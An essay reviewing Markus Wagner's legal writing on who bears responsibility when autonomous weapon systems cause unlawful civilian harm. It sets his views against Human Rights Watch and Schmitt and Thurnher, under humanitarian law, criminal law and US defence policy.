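# Markus Wagner on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law

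## The rules on responsibility in war, and Wagner's first papers, 2011–2012

Markus Wagner is an international lawyer who wrote some of the early legal studies of autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human input once activated. He taught at the University of Miami from 2009 to 2016, then at Warwick, and has worked in Australia since 2018, according to his University of Wollongong staff profile, *Markus Wagner*. Most of his recent research concerns international economic law. His papers on weapons date from his Miami years. In them, he gradually works through the question of who is legally responsible when such a weapon causes unlawful harm.

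### The rules an attack can break

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. The two rules that matter most for harm to civilians appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Both are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the treaty.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Objects can change status. For example, a bridge that commuters use becomes a military objective once an army moves supplies across it and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

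Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The protocol does not define "excessive". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack that kills many civilians can be lawful, and one that kills nobody by luck can be unlawful. The rule therefore requires someone to weigh the expected harm against the advantage before the weapon is launched. With an autonomous weapon, it is not obvious who that person is, and much of Wagner's argument stems from that difficulty.

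### Three routes to responsibility

State responsibility is a state's duty to answer, and make reparation, for wrongful acts attributable to it. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules of international law, wrote the standard text, the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is seldom hard when an army uses the weapon, because armed forces are organs of the state. A claimant generally does not have to prove that anyone meant harm, unless the rule in question requires intent, as the ban on genocide does.

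Breach is the harder condition to meet. Proportionality depends on the harm expected from an attack, so civilian deaths from a fault that nobody could have foreseen may not breach it. A state that is held responsible pays compensation or apologises, but nobody goes to prison.

Individual criminal responsibility, a person's liability to punishment for a crime such as a war crime, comes in two forms. People are directly responsible for their own part in a crime, such as carrying out or ordering an unlawful attack. A prosecutor must prove both the act and the state of mind that the crime requires, known as the mental element. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. For disproportionate attacks, it sets a higher bar than Additional Protocol I, because the accused must have launched the attack knowing that the civilian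 harm would be *clearly* excessive. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar for the mental element in attacks on civilians. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general in the siege of Sarajevo, it accepted recklessness but not negligence.

Under command responsibility, a superior can be held responsible for a crime they neither ordered nor took part in. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinate who committed the crime, known or had reason to know of it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine presupposes that both superior and subordinate are human. A machine has no mental element that a court could recognise, so it cannot commit the subordinate's crime in the ordinary sense.

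An accountability gap exists when a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person meets the conditions for either form of criminal responsibility. The state may still owe reparation.

### Where the "responsibility gap" came from

Philosophers had described the problem before Wagner wrote about it. In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" for the problem posed by machines that learn while in use. He argued that a manufacturer or operator is held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, and at some point nobody has enough control over it to be fairly blamed.

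Robert Sparrow applied this idea to war in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself. It seemed unfair to blame either human for choices that neither could foresee or control, and it seemed to make no sense to punish a machine. Because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it, Sparrow concluded that sending autonomous weapons into battle would be unethical. His claim is about fairness, and a court applies different tests. Wagner cited the article in 2012, but for a technical point about how existing weapons recognise targets.

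### Three classes of weapon

Wagner spoke on the subject at Oxford in February 2011, in a seminar called *The Battlefield from Afar*, and published "Taking Humans Out of the Loop: Implications for International Humanitarian Law" the same year. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A human in the loop takes part in each decision to attack. Two years later, Schmitt (2013) listed the article in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* among a handful of works on whether such weapons are lawful.

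The book chapter that followed, *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (Wagner, 2012), is the fullest of the early texts. It sorts unmanned weapons into remotely operated, automated and autonomous systems.

Remotely operated systems include the Predator and Reaper drones, which crews fly by satellite link, sometimes from thousands of miles away. One operator may control several vehicles, but a person still decides whether and how to attack, so Wagner holds that it remains clear who is responsible. The legal conditions for responsibility are the same at any distance. The operator performs the act, and investigators can ask what the operator saw and knew.

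Automated systems run without an operator once in action. Wagner's examples include the V-1 and V-2 weapons that Germany fired at Britain in the Second World War, automated sentry guns, and munitions that sense their targets. People enter the necessary data beforehand, and the weapon then fires or detonates on certain cues. Wagner worries about those cues, since a badly chosen one can cause the weapon to violate the rule of distinction. But he does not think automation makes it harder to say who is responsible.

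Autonomous systems need no human input during the mission or immediately before it, beyond tasks such as fuelling and arming. Their software chooses which targets to engage, when and by what means, rather than being programmed to hit a specific object. Wagner wrote in 2012 that no such weapon had yet been used in combat. He thought their arrival could make it "considerably more complicated" to assign responsibility, and he applied this concern only to autonomous systems.

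The line is presumably drawn there because a person who loads target data into an automated weapon has in effect chosen the target in advance, while a person who launches an autonomous weapon has chosen a mission but not the targets.

The boundary is less firm than it looks in the scheme, though. Wagner at one point describes both remotely operated and automated weapons as having a human operator in the loop, but a page later says that automated weapons involve no operator during deployment. The designers of a sentry gun, for example, may have set it to fire at any moving figure of human size, a much broader target than a specific object. The software's choice is a matter of degree, and responsibility presumably blurs by degrees too. In a note to a short conference paper, *Beyond the Drone Debate* (2012), Wagner points out that an autonomous weapon can also run under remote control or automatically,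 depending on the circumstances. An investigator would first have to establish which mode the weapon was in when it fired.

Wagner writes that responsibility for weapons in the autonomous class could fall on the programmer, the decision-makers who admitted the weapon into military service, the commanding officers at the tactical or strategic level, or the soldiers who deploy it. He lists only individuals, leaving out the state and the manufacturer as a company.

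### From the attack to the programming stage

Most of the chapter concerns whether an autonomous weapon could obey the law at all. On distinction, Wagner accepts that software can match a tank's shape and dimensions against stored data well enough to attack some kinds of target accurately. People are much harder to classify. He adapts a scenario in which soldiers approach a house after a tip about insurgents. Two boys carrying the kirpan, a dagger that Sikhs wear for religious reasons, run towards the gate after a ball. Their father runs after them, shouting in a language the soldiers do not understand. A human would probably see a frightened parent and two children at play, but a system looking for blades and fast movement might register three attackers. Wagner wrote that telling the difference was far beyond the robotics of the time.

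Wagner's most important point about responsibility comes in his discussion of proportionality. The pilot of a manned aircraft or the operator of a drone judges a particular target at a particular time and decides whether to release the weapon. With a fully autonomous weapon, Wagner argues, that decision moves to the programming stage. Programmers have to decide in advance what a combatant would otherwise decide on the spot, including whether an attack is proportionate.

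They would have to give the software a value for the military advantage of each possible attack, a level of acceptable civilian loss, and a way of relating the two as circumstances change. The software would also have to choose whichever weapon on board would achieve the aim with the least harm. It would have to follow the army's own rules of engagement, which can change during a war, as they did in Afghanistan after strikes that hit civilians. Where important information is missing, Wagner says, the weapon would have to abort the attack or refer the decision to a human. If it refers the decision, a person is deciding again, and responsibility can be traced as it was before.

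Moving the decision to the programming stage makes the conditions for direct responsibility hard to meet. A criminal court has to establish what the accused knew and intended about a given attack. The programmer made something like the decision, perhaps years earlier, without knowing anything about the particular village or convoy attacked. The soldier who launched the weapon performed the last human act but did not make the judgement that went wrong. Wagner does not spell out this division in 2012, but his later argument depends on it.

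One can dispute the step itself. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, agrees in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015) that armies cannot at present hand the proportionality analysis to a machine. But according to a later post on Völkerrechtsblog, Crootof argues that they don't need to, because the human commander alone must make the assessment before deploying the weapon or authorising its use. On that view, the judgement moves back only as far as the commander, and responsibility stays with someone who can already be held to account under military law.

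The treaty partly supports Crootof. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which describes a commander better than a software engineer. But the same article requires the attacker to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who made the assessment at noon cannot call off the attack at three o'clock if the weapon is out of contact and a school bus has pulled up beside the target. The longer the weapon operates alone, the more of the judgement rests with the software, and the stronger Wagner's point becomes.

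### The general and the compound

If the programmers accept the task, they have to decide whose judgement to copy. Wagner addresses this with a story about a high-ranking general who watched two hours of video in an office on another continent and then ordered a compound destroyed.

Singer (2009) tells the story in more detail in *Tactical Generals*. The four-star general watched on a live feed from a Predator as two insurgent leaders slipped into a group of houses. Others came and went, openly carrying weapons. The general concluded that the compound was a legitimate target and that any civilians inside must have known what it was used for. He ordered the strike and picked the size of the bomb himself.

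Wagner calls this reading of the law debatable at the very least. The insurgents' use of the compound could well make it a military objective, but that alone would not remove the protection of the civilians inside. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and knowing that armed men are next door does not count as taking part. Their likely deaths still had to be weighed against the military advantage of the attack. The general seems to have treated their presumed knowledge as a reason to leave those deaths out, or at least to give them less weight.

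Wagner argues from this story that if a senior officer with two hours to think can apply the rules so questionably, it is far from clear whose analysis should go into software that will decide similar cases. Commanders differ among themselves, and Wagner is sure that they would differ from a human rights lawyer, so an engineer has no single set of proportionality judgements to copy.

The story also shows that responsibility is simple when a person decides. Singer remarks that the general, as the ultimate commander, would have been accountable if the strike had gone wrong. An investigator could ask him what he saw and why he thought it was enough to justify the strike. If programmers had built his reasoning into a thousand weapons, they would repeat the same doubtful judgement wherever armed men walked into a house, and the general would have ordered none of the strikes.

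### Remote targets only

In 2012 Wagner concluded that fully autonomous weapons could lawfully attack only remote targets, where the risk to civilians is minimal and the user is certain of this when the mission begins. In the abstract of *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, he adds that such situations make up a fraction of modern military operations and that existing weapons work just as well in them.

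Wagner's two arguments for this conclusion have aged differently. His argument about distinction depends on the machines of 2012, and he hedges it accordingly, while his argument about proportionality depends mainly on disagreement among states over what the rule requires, which better software cannot resolve.

Wagner does not draw out what this restriction implies for responsibility. If using the weapon is unlawful wherever civilians may be present, an officer who sends it into a town has already made an unlawful choice. A prosecutor can start from that choice, though proving the officer's state of mind may still be difficult. But if an officer sends the weapon in good faith against a remote target and it kills people nobody had reason to expect there, it is doubtful whether anyone broke a rule.

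Wagner did not pursue either case in 2012. He says in the chapter that he will discuss the four candidates later, but he never does, and he ends by asking whether states should let such systems kill people at all. The question of who is responsible was still open when Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) appeared that November, and Wagner did not discuss it at length until *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* (2014).

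## Human Rights Watch and its critics, 2012–2013

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012 with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both, researched and wrote it. Much of it covers whether a machine could comply with distinction and proportionality, as Wagner's early papers had. Chapter VI takes up the question of responsibility, which Wagner had left open, and considers whether it could fall on the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself. Wagner had not listed the manufacturer or the robot, but he had listed the officials who admit a weapon into service, whom Human Rights Watch leaves out.

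Human Rights Watch wants accountability to deter future harm to civilians and give victims a sense of retribution. It also asks whether it would be fair to blame each candidate for responsibility, a test it takes from Sparrow and Matthias. The chapter mixes legal and moral objections, although a court might convict someone whom a philosopher would excuse.

### The commander

Because soldiers make their own choices, the law holds commanders responsible for their soldiers' actions only in narrow circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that holding a commander responsible for a machine that picks its own targets would be unfair for the same reason. This comparison overlooks that a court can still try the soldier if it lets the commander off, while there may be nobody else to try if a machine did the killing.

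The narrow circumstances are those of command responsibility, which Human Rights Watch considers ill suited to autonomous weapons. Commanders did not program the machine, so they may not see the danger before they launch it. If they realise during the mission that it is about to commit a crime, they cannot reprogram it in time, because its designers meant it to operate fully autonomously. They also cannot effectively punish a robot afterwards.

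Whether a commander could stop the machine depends partly on its design. Engineers could give it an abort command and still let it choose its own targets. Human Rights Watch counts some supervised weapons as fully autonomous, such as those whose operators have too little time to override a decision to fire. The argument is therefore strongest when the operator has lost contact with the weapon or the attack is over in seconds.

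Human Rights Watch concedes that command responsibility would probably apply if a commander knew in advance that the weapon might act unlawfully against civilians and recklessly deployed it anyway, and it calls this result legally appropriate. In every other case, it expects the commander to escape responsibility.

That concession is narrower than the doctrine as Human Rights Watch describes it, which also covers superiors who should have known of a crime. That could include a commander who never opened the test reports. The organisation does not explain why that commander would not be held responsible.

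It may also have been wrong to treat the reckless commander as a case of command responsibility. That doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, which a machine cannot commit, so the commander's own act of launching the weapon looks more like a case of direct responsibility. The prosecutor would then have to prove the mental element of the attack itself, and a reckless commander might be guilty by the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard but not by the Rome Statute's.

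### The programmer and the manufacturer

An unlawful attack could also be blamed on a design flaw, and so on the people who made the weapon. Human Rights Watch argues that programmers shape the machine's later choices but cannot predict all of them in a complex battle. Following Sparrow, it accepts that blaming programmers would be fair if they had been negligent. But it says that international humanitarian law punishes only those who cause an unlawful act intentionally, so a negligent programmer would escape punishment despite deserving blame.

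This account of the law is too narrow. It rests on a footnote in *Losing Humanity* in which Human Rights Watch equates "willfully", the word used in Additional Protocol I, with "intentionally". In the Galić judgment, which the report cites elsewhere on proportionality, the tribunal interpreted the same word to include recklessness. On that reading, programmers might be guilty if they knew that their software kept mistaking farmers for fighters and approved it for use anyway, though an honest coding error would not be a crime. A prosecutor would still have to show that they took part in the attack or knowingly assisted it.

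Human Rights Watch considers holding the manufacturer responsible through product liability, the branch of civil law under which a company pays for harm caused by defective goods. Under strict liability, a claimant need not prove that the company was at fault, which would give manufacturers a reason to build reliable weapons. Human Rights Watch doubts that this would work, because courts do not usually punish arms makers for how armies use their products, particularly if the makers disclosed the risk of malfunction to the buyer. It also thinks it highly unlikely that any company would sell such a weapon if it had to pay for every unlawful use.

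The last point is an odd objection from an organisation that wants these weapons banned. If strict liability drove every manufacturer out of the business, it would do much of what a ban is meant to do. The objection makes more sense as a prediction that governments would never impose such liability on their own suppliers.

The more serious difficulty is that product liability depends on victims bringing a civil suit, and war often leaves them poor and far from home. Human Rights Watch considers it unrealistic to expect them to sue a manufacturer in a foreign court, even where the law would let them recover damages. Its *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) also describes a legal obstacle in the United States. The federal government allows some civil suits against itself, but not suits over its discretionary decisions or the combat activities of its forces. Contractors can rely on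 similar protection, which would block most claims against the makers of autonomous weapons.

### The robot, and the case for a ban

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Human Rights Watch quotes Armin Krishnan, whose 2009 book was about killer robots. He thought it nonsensical to hold any existing robot responsible but did not rule it out for the distant future. To punish the machine, an army could destroy it or restrict its programming. The organisation doubts that altering software would satisfy anyone seeking retribution, and the threat would deter the machine only if it understood that punishment would follow.

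It also argues that punishing people would not change how robots behave, since a robot would feel no remorse when somebody else went to prison. The robot would indeed feel no remorse, but punishment can still influence its behaviour by deterring the people who build and use it. A commander who fears prosecution may leave the weapon in its depot, and an engineer may test it for another year.

Human Rights Watch concludes that none of the four options would effectively deter violations or give victims meaningful retribution. It calls for a binding treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, partly because it is easier to identify somebody to hold accountable when a human decides to fire. Besides the accountability argument in chapter VI, the organisation argues that the machines could not obey the law and would lack the compassion that sometimes restrains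 soldiers. The accountability argument differs from these because better software would not necessarily remove it, since a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier would still make some.

### The military lawyers' reply

The first reply came within three months from Michael Schmitt, then chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accepted that it was reasonable to ask whom to hold responsible, but thought Human Rights Watch had started from a false premise. He expanded the article later that year with Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer in the same department. Human Rights Watch had already cited Thurnher in *Losing Humanity* as a supporter of autonomous weapons who still wanted them to have a human override.

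In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue that a human may still be responsible for what a weapon does even if no human controls the particular engagement. In the February article, Schmitt had supported this by pointing out that a human must decide how to program the system. The joint article adds that a human must also decide when to launch it. This matters because the case they consider most likely depends on the decision to launch.

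Schmitt and Thurnher begin with a weapon that someone has programmed to commit war crimes. They think it self-evident that the programmer would be accountable. So would the programmer's commander or civilian supervisor, if they knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing to stop the weapon's use. A superior who found out only afterwards would be accountable for failing to act against the people involved.

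Schmitt and Thurnher hope that nobody will ever program an autonomous weapon to commit war crimes. They think it much more likely that somebody will misuse a weapon that has no such programming. For example, they say that an operator who sends a system that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander would also be guilty if they ordered the attack, knew it was coming and failed to stop it, or learned of it later and failed to hold anyone accountable.

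Schmitt and Thurnher explain that Iraq could lawfully have fired its inaccurate Scud missiles at troops in open desert during the Gulf War of 1990–91, but acted unlawfully when it fired them towards cities. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert. The legal fault lies in a person's decision to use such a weapon in the wrong place.

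The cases that Schmitt and Thurnher describe largely answer Human Rights Watch's argument about command responsibility. The organisation had treated the robot as the subordinate and pointed out that a commander cannot punish a robot. In these cases, the subordinate is the operator or the programmer, whom a commander can stop or discipline. But if the operator is innocent, there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

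Schmitt and Thurnher also conclude rather quickly that the operator is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach, its term for the most serious violations, only if the attacker acts wilfully and knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. An operator who wrongly believed that the village was empty might lack that knowledge. They later confine liability to people who "knowingly use the system" and their superiors, but a person can knowingly use a weapon without knowing what it will do.

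Schmitt and Thurnher are much more protective of designers, calling it "spurious" to suggest that designers risk liability for war crimes unless they specifically designed the system to commit one. The February article has no such passage.

This is hard to reconcile with their own account of how the weapons would work. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that human judgement first enters when somebody programs the system, which for a weapon with fixed settings happens during development. A developer might decide, for example, that destroying a tank is worth the death of one civilian, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. They treat the commander's choice to send the weapon into battle as decisive, since a commander who finds the setting too permissive can leave the weapon behind. That reasoning holds if the commander understands the setting. But if a designer hid a known fault,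 the commander would be relying on false information, and it is hard to see why the designer should escape responsibility merely because nobody had set out to build a criminal weapon.

### Careful use, unlawful result

Both sides would hold a person responsible for programming a weapon to commit crimes, and a commander responsible for recklessly sending it among civilians. Suppose the commander is careful. The weapon has passed its tests, reconnaissance shows no civilians nearby, and the commander sets a low limit on civilian harm. An hour later, a family drives into the area and starts unloading irrigation pipes from a truck. The software classifies the family as a rocket crew, and the weapon kills them.

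When Human Rights Watch answered Schmitt and Thurnher in 2014, it focused on cases of this kind. It agreed that the law could deal with people who intentionally misused or built such weapons, but thought it perhaps more likely that nobody would know the weapon was going to do anything illegal. Its examples were an attack whose harm to civilians obviously outweighed its military value and an attack on a civilian whom a reasonable human would have recognised as one. Human Rights Watch went further in *Shaking the Foundations*, published the same month, writing that people would probably escape accountability unless they clearly intended to commit a crime. That standard leaves out the reckless commander discussed in *Losing Humanity*, and the earlier position is better.

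Schmitt and Thurnher do not discuss the careful commander in their section on accountability, so their answer has to come from what they write about the rules of attack. In a footnote on proportionality, they imagine an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. If five would not have been excessive, the attacker has not broken the rule. For autonomous weapons, they ask whether the commander's decision to use the system was reasonable, given its accuracy, the doubt about who was present and how quickly the surroundings might change. By that test, probably neither the commander nor anyone else in the irrigation case has broken a rule.

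So their reply is that there was no crime. This is coherent, but it fits badly with their conclusion that humans "will always be accountable" for the use of autonomous weapons. Somebody would have to explain the launch, but if the explanation was satisfactory, nobody would be held responsible for the deaths.

Human Rights Watch argues that the attack should be judged by whether the weapon's targeting determination was reasonable when it struck, rather than at the moment of launch. Deciding to deploy a weapon differs from deciding to attack, and the commander has to rely on predictions by programmers and manufacturers who cannot foresee every condition. On this view, the killing of the family is unlawful even though the commander was careful. The two sides would agree that no one goes to prison, but they disagree about whether anyone or anything broke the law.

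As a matter of criminal law, Schmitt and Thurnher have the better argument. A court tries people for what they did and knew, and it cannot try a machine for being unreasonable. Their test also leaves fewer cases uncovered than it first appears. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the more time has passed since a human last programmed the system, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. For instance, the software may rely on a study of how people in the area usually move, and those habits change. A commander who leaves the weapon searching for targets for a month on old data is no longer being careful.

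Schmitt and Thurnher expect armies to want autonomous weapons because an enemy can jam the link to a human operator and because combat may become too fast for people to follow. But in those conditions, nobody can correct a weapon's mistake. Schmitt and Thurnher also describe an American project for an unmanned vessel that would hunt submarines for up to 90 days, although its designers at first intended a human to approve each attack.

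Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reports the view of Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, that a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely but mistakenly believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a crime. Heller thinks accountability gaps for autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. Bo agrees that accidents without intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes, but argues that lawyers should not accept the gap as inevitable. At the time, Bo knew of no prosecution for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems.

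Heller's comparison works well for mistakes that a sensible soldier might also have made, but less well for the two examples that Human Rights Watch gave in 2014, in which no reasonable person would have fired. If a soldier shoots someone who is plainly a civilian, a court may infer that the soldier knew or did not care. A court cannot infer this about software, and it is harder to show that the commander foresaw such a strange error, so the machine does seem to widen the existing gap in these cases.

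Neither side relies on state responsibility in its section on accountability, though Schmitt and Thurnher could easily have given it as an answer. It would help most where a commander had been negligent, because an unreasonable launch can breach the rules of attack, and the state would then owe reparation even if nobody could prove recklessness. It would help less after a careful launch, which on Schmitt and Thurnher's account may not have breached the rules.

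Reparation would do little to provide the retribution that Human Rights Watch wanted. But the organisation also worried that victims of war could not realistically sue a manufacturer abroad, and the victims' own government could bring a claim against the responsible state without requiring them to go to court.

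## Wagner's fullest account, 2014: each candidate examined

Wagner's longest work on the subject, *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*, came out in the Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law in 2014. (The citation in the journal's online repository gives the wrong year, 2021.) We Robot's *Markus Wagner on "The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law"* (2012) announces an early version, which he presented at a robotics conference in Miami seven months before *Losing Humanity* appeared. In the 2014 article's section on individual responsibility, Wagner takes up the question he had left open in the 2012 chapter.

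Wagner begins by pointing out that, for most of history, the people held responsible for crimes were those who had fought or stood guard at the front, while the superiors who designed the system usually escaped. The Nuremberg and Tokyo trials after the Second World War changed this somewhat, but he thinks the pattern persists. An autonomous weapon would remove the soldier whom courts have usually punished, so responsibility would fall on someone higher up or on no one.

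In the introduction, Wagner warns that widespread use of autonomous weapons could dilute personal responsibility until it no longer deters much, both in decisions about particular missions and in the decision to go to war.

### Two paradoxes

According to Wagner, autonomous weapons create at least two paradoxes. One is that the people who plan an operation are further from the fighting and yet have less influence over it, because the weapon acts on its code. Drones had increased the distance without reducing the influence. The general in Singer's story, for example, was on another continent but still picked the size of the bomb.

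Planners would not necessarily have less influence overall. A general who sends a platoon into a village cannot control whether a frightened private opens fire. With software, the general's staff could set the search area, the types of target and the limit on civilian harm, and every weapon would apply the same settings. The planners would have less influence over any single shot but more over the pattern across many shots. But criminal trials concern particular attacks, so Wagner's point still holds for the cases a prosecutor would bring.

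The other paradox is that autonomy, which distinguishes these weapons from drones and sentry guns, also makes responsibility hard to assign. Wagner adds that the problem gets worse as people move further from the fighting, psychologically and in time as well as physically. "Paradox" may be too strong a word, since an army that wanted clearer responsibility could buy weapons with less autonomy.

Wagner gives reasons to doubt that armies will. Military planners insist that a human will stay in the loop, but tight budgets and better technology will probably lead to small teams supervising a much larger force. An operator with forty vehicles may have no time to examine the one about to fire. Wagner considers criminal responsibility an especially acute problem in that situation. The operator is an obvious defendant because they are nominally in charge, but they had no chance to form the knowledge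 or intent that a court would look for. Convicting the operator anyway would repeat the history Wagner starts with, in which people with little power take the blame for a system that others designed.

### Organized irresponsibility

Wagner quotes a warning that the technology's many components and the many levels of decision behind its use could produce an "accountability gap or vacuum". He also calls this "organized irresponsibility", a phrase the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used in the 1980s for pollution and other hazards that whole institutions produce but nobody can trace to a particular culprit.

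Suppose one company trains the software that recognises vehicles, and another writes the code that ranks targets. A testing officer approves the weapon after tests on a desert range, a procurement board accepts the results, and a captain launches the weapon near a town. Each may have followed the rules of their own office. If the weapon then destroys an ambulance, each can point to someone else's part in it.

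Wagner proposes determining who can be held responsible, and under what circumstances, before or during further development of the weapons, and certainly before anyone deploys them. A government could do much of this by requiring the captain to read the test reports and the board to reject any weapon that nobody has tested in a town, so that a failure would be somebody's breach of duty.

But a government cannot make the captain guilty of a war crime by naming the captain in advance as the responsible person, because most legal systems, as Wagner notes, require proof of intent. Assigning responsibility in advance therefore helps when people were confused about their duties, but much less when everyone did their duty and nobody knew what the weapon would do.

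### The machine

Wagner first considers whether the machine itself could be responsible and concludes that it could not. It may cause the harm, but most legal systems require moral agency for criminal guilt, and the machine has none. He also doubts that a machine could ever suffer from punishment, so the threat of punishment would not deter it. Human Rights Watch had reached the same conclusion.

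Wagner adds that shutting down one machine would not solve the problem, because every other machine with the same code would have the same fault. He thinks it somewhat improbable that the whole fleet would be shut down, because that would be so expensive. He concludes that holding the machine responsible is possible in theory but neither useful nor feasible.

Wagner may be too pessimistic about fleets. In 2019 aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes, at enormous cost to the manufacturer and the airlines. An army at war would be under more pressure to keep its weapons in use, but it could do the same. Grounding a fleet is a safety measure, though, and doesn't establish who should be held responsible for the deaths that prompted it.

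### The programmer

The programmer is a more realistic candidate, because the weapon's decisions depend on software. Wagner says a programmer who did not act with a guilty mind would have to have been negligent to be held responsible. He finds negligence hard to establish for a weapon meant to make discretionary decisions. Its code may come from several sources and behave unexpectedly when the parts run together. It may also act differently depending on which sensor supplies the data. The programmers may be unable to predict everything it will do in a changing battle.

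Wagner therefore thinks a court could establish negligence only if the designers have not built the system to learn independently from its past behaviour, or if they were negligent in supervising the development of the software for discretionary decisions.

The condition about learning may be less generous to designers than it first looks. Somebody who lets a weapon keep learning after its last test has chosen to send out an untested version. That choice may itself be careless, and the condition about supervision seems broad enough to cover it. Many image-recognition systems also learn from examples during development and then stay fixed, so engineers can test the exact version the army will use, even though no programmer wrote its rules by hand. A negligence case would then be more about the tests the engineers ran or skipped than about any line of code.

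Negligence is not enough for most war crimes, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on national law, such as an offence of negligent killing.

Overall, Wagner thinks it may be difficult, "although not impossible", to attribute responsibility to programmers. This places him between the two sides of the 2012–2013 debate. Human Rights Watch thought negligent programmers deserved blame but would escape punishment, while Schmitt and Thurnher thought designers faced little risk unless they had set out to build a criminal weapon.

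### The officers

Wagner calls the officers who set the parameters for an engagement a natural starting point for assigning responsibility, because the weapons are military tools. He distinguishes their direct responsibility, which arises from acts or omissions that support a violation, from command responsibility.

These officers are better candidates for direct responsibility than the programmer because they know the place, date and purpose of the attack. If a major sets a weapon to search a market district for six hours, a court can infer a good deal from that choice. Omissions matter too, because an officer who leaves the limit on civilian harm at the factory setting has also made a choice about the attack.

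The distinction matters most when the person who launched the weapon was innocent. A colonel might bear command responsibility if a lieutenant deliberately extended the search area to take in a hospital and the colonel found out and did nothing. If the lieutenant chose the settings carefully and the software made the mistake, the colonel could be responsible only for what he or she personally did or failed to do.

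Wagner's section concerns individuals, and his table of contents has no heading for state responsibility. None of his reasons for excluding the machine or limiting the programmer's liability would excuse the state, because its army remains a state organ whichever person or program selected the target.

### Two readings of "appropriate care"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in the same month that Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The department kept the wording of this requirement almost unchanged when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

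Schmitt and Thurnher cite this requirement to support their view that people remain accountable. Wagner calls the approach laudable and treats it as an attempt to avoid organized irresponsibility. But he says it does not clearly address the fact that an operator cannot necessarily predict everything the weapon will do.

The sentence identifies the people who have a duty, but it doesn't specify how much care is appropriate for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot fully foresee. It is also internal policy, so an officer who breaks it might face discipline without having committed a war crime. "Care" is a term from negligence law, and a war crimes prosecutor generally has to prove more than negligence.

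Wagner's criticism fits this one sentence better than it fits the directive as a whole. Schmitt and Thurnher reproduce the conditions that the 2012 version set for weapons outside the permitted classes. A fully autonomous lethal weapon would have had to meet them. Its design had to let it finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask a human for instructions. Reviewers had to see tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. Operators needed training that explained the limits of the system's autonomy, and controls they could readily understand.

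These conditions limit how far the weapon can depart from what its users expect, though they do not make it predictable. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it. Their approval would not make them criminals if something went wrong, but an investigator would at least know who had approved the weapon, which is part of what Wagner wanted.

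### Must an autonomous weapon be unpredictable?

Wagner adds that a fully predictable system is arguably not autonomous, either as the term is properly understood or as the directive defines it.

Wagner is wrong about the directive. Its definition depends on whether the weapon still needs a person to choose its targets after activation, and does not mention predictability. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the close-in gun on US Navy ships, which the crew can program to fire automatically at incoming missiles according to their speed and altitude. An engineer could state beforehand exactly which combinations of speed and altitude would make it fire, but it would still fire without anyone pulling the trigger. Schmitt and Thurnher count it as an autonomous system, though they note that others call such weapons automatic. Wagner would presumably call it automated, so part of the disagreement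 is about labels.

Predicting how a program responds is also different from predicting what it will encounter. The engineer may know how the gun reacts to every possible speed and altitude without knowing what will fly past the ship on a given day. A completely fixed program may rarely surprise its operator at sea but can do so often in a town. Wagner himself gives the changing battlefield as a reason programmers cannot foresee everything the software will do.

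Wagner's argument about responsibility could therefore rest on a weaker premise, that the operator of an autonomous weapon usually cannot predict its particular targets. This would avoid the awkward result that a weapon stops being autonomous once better engineering makes it predictable.

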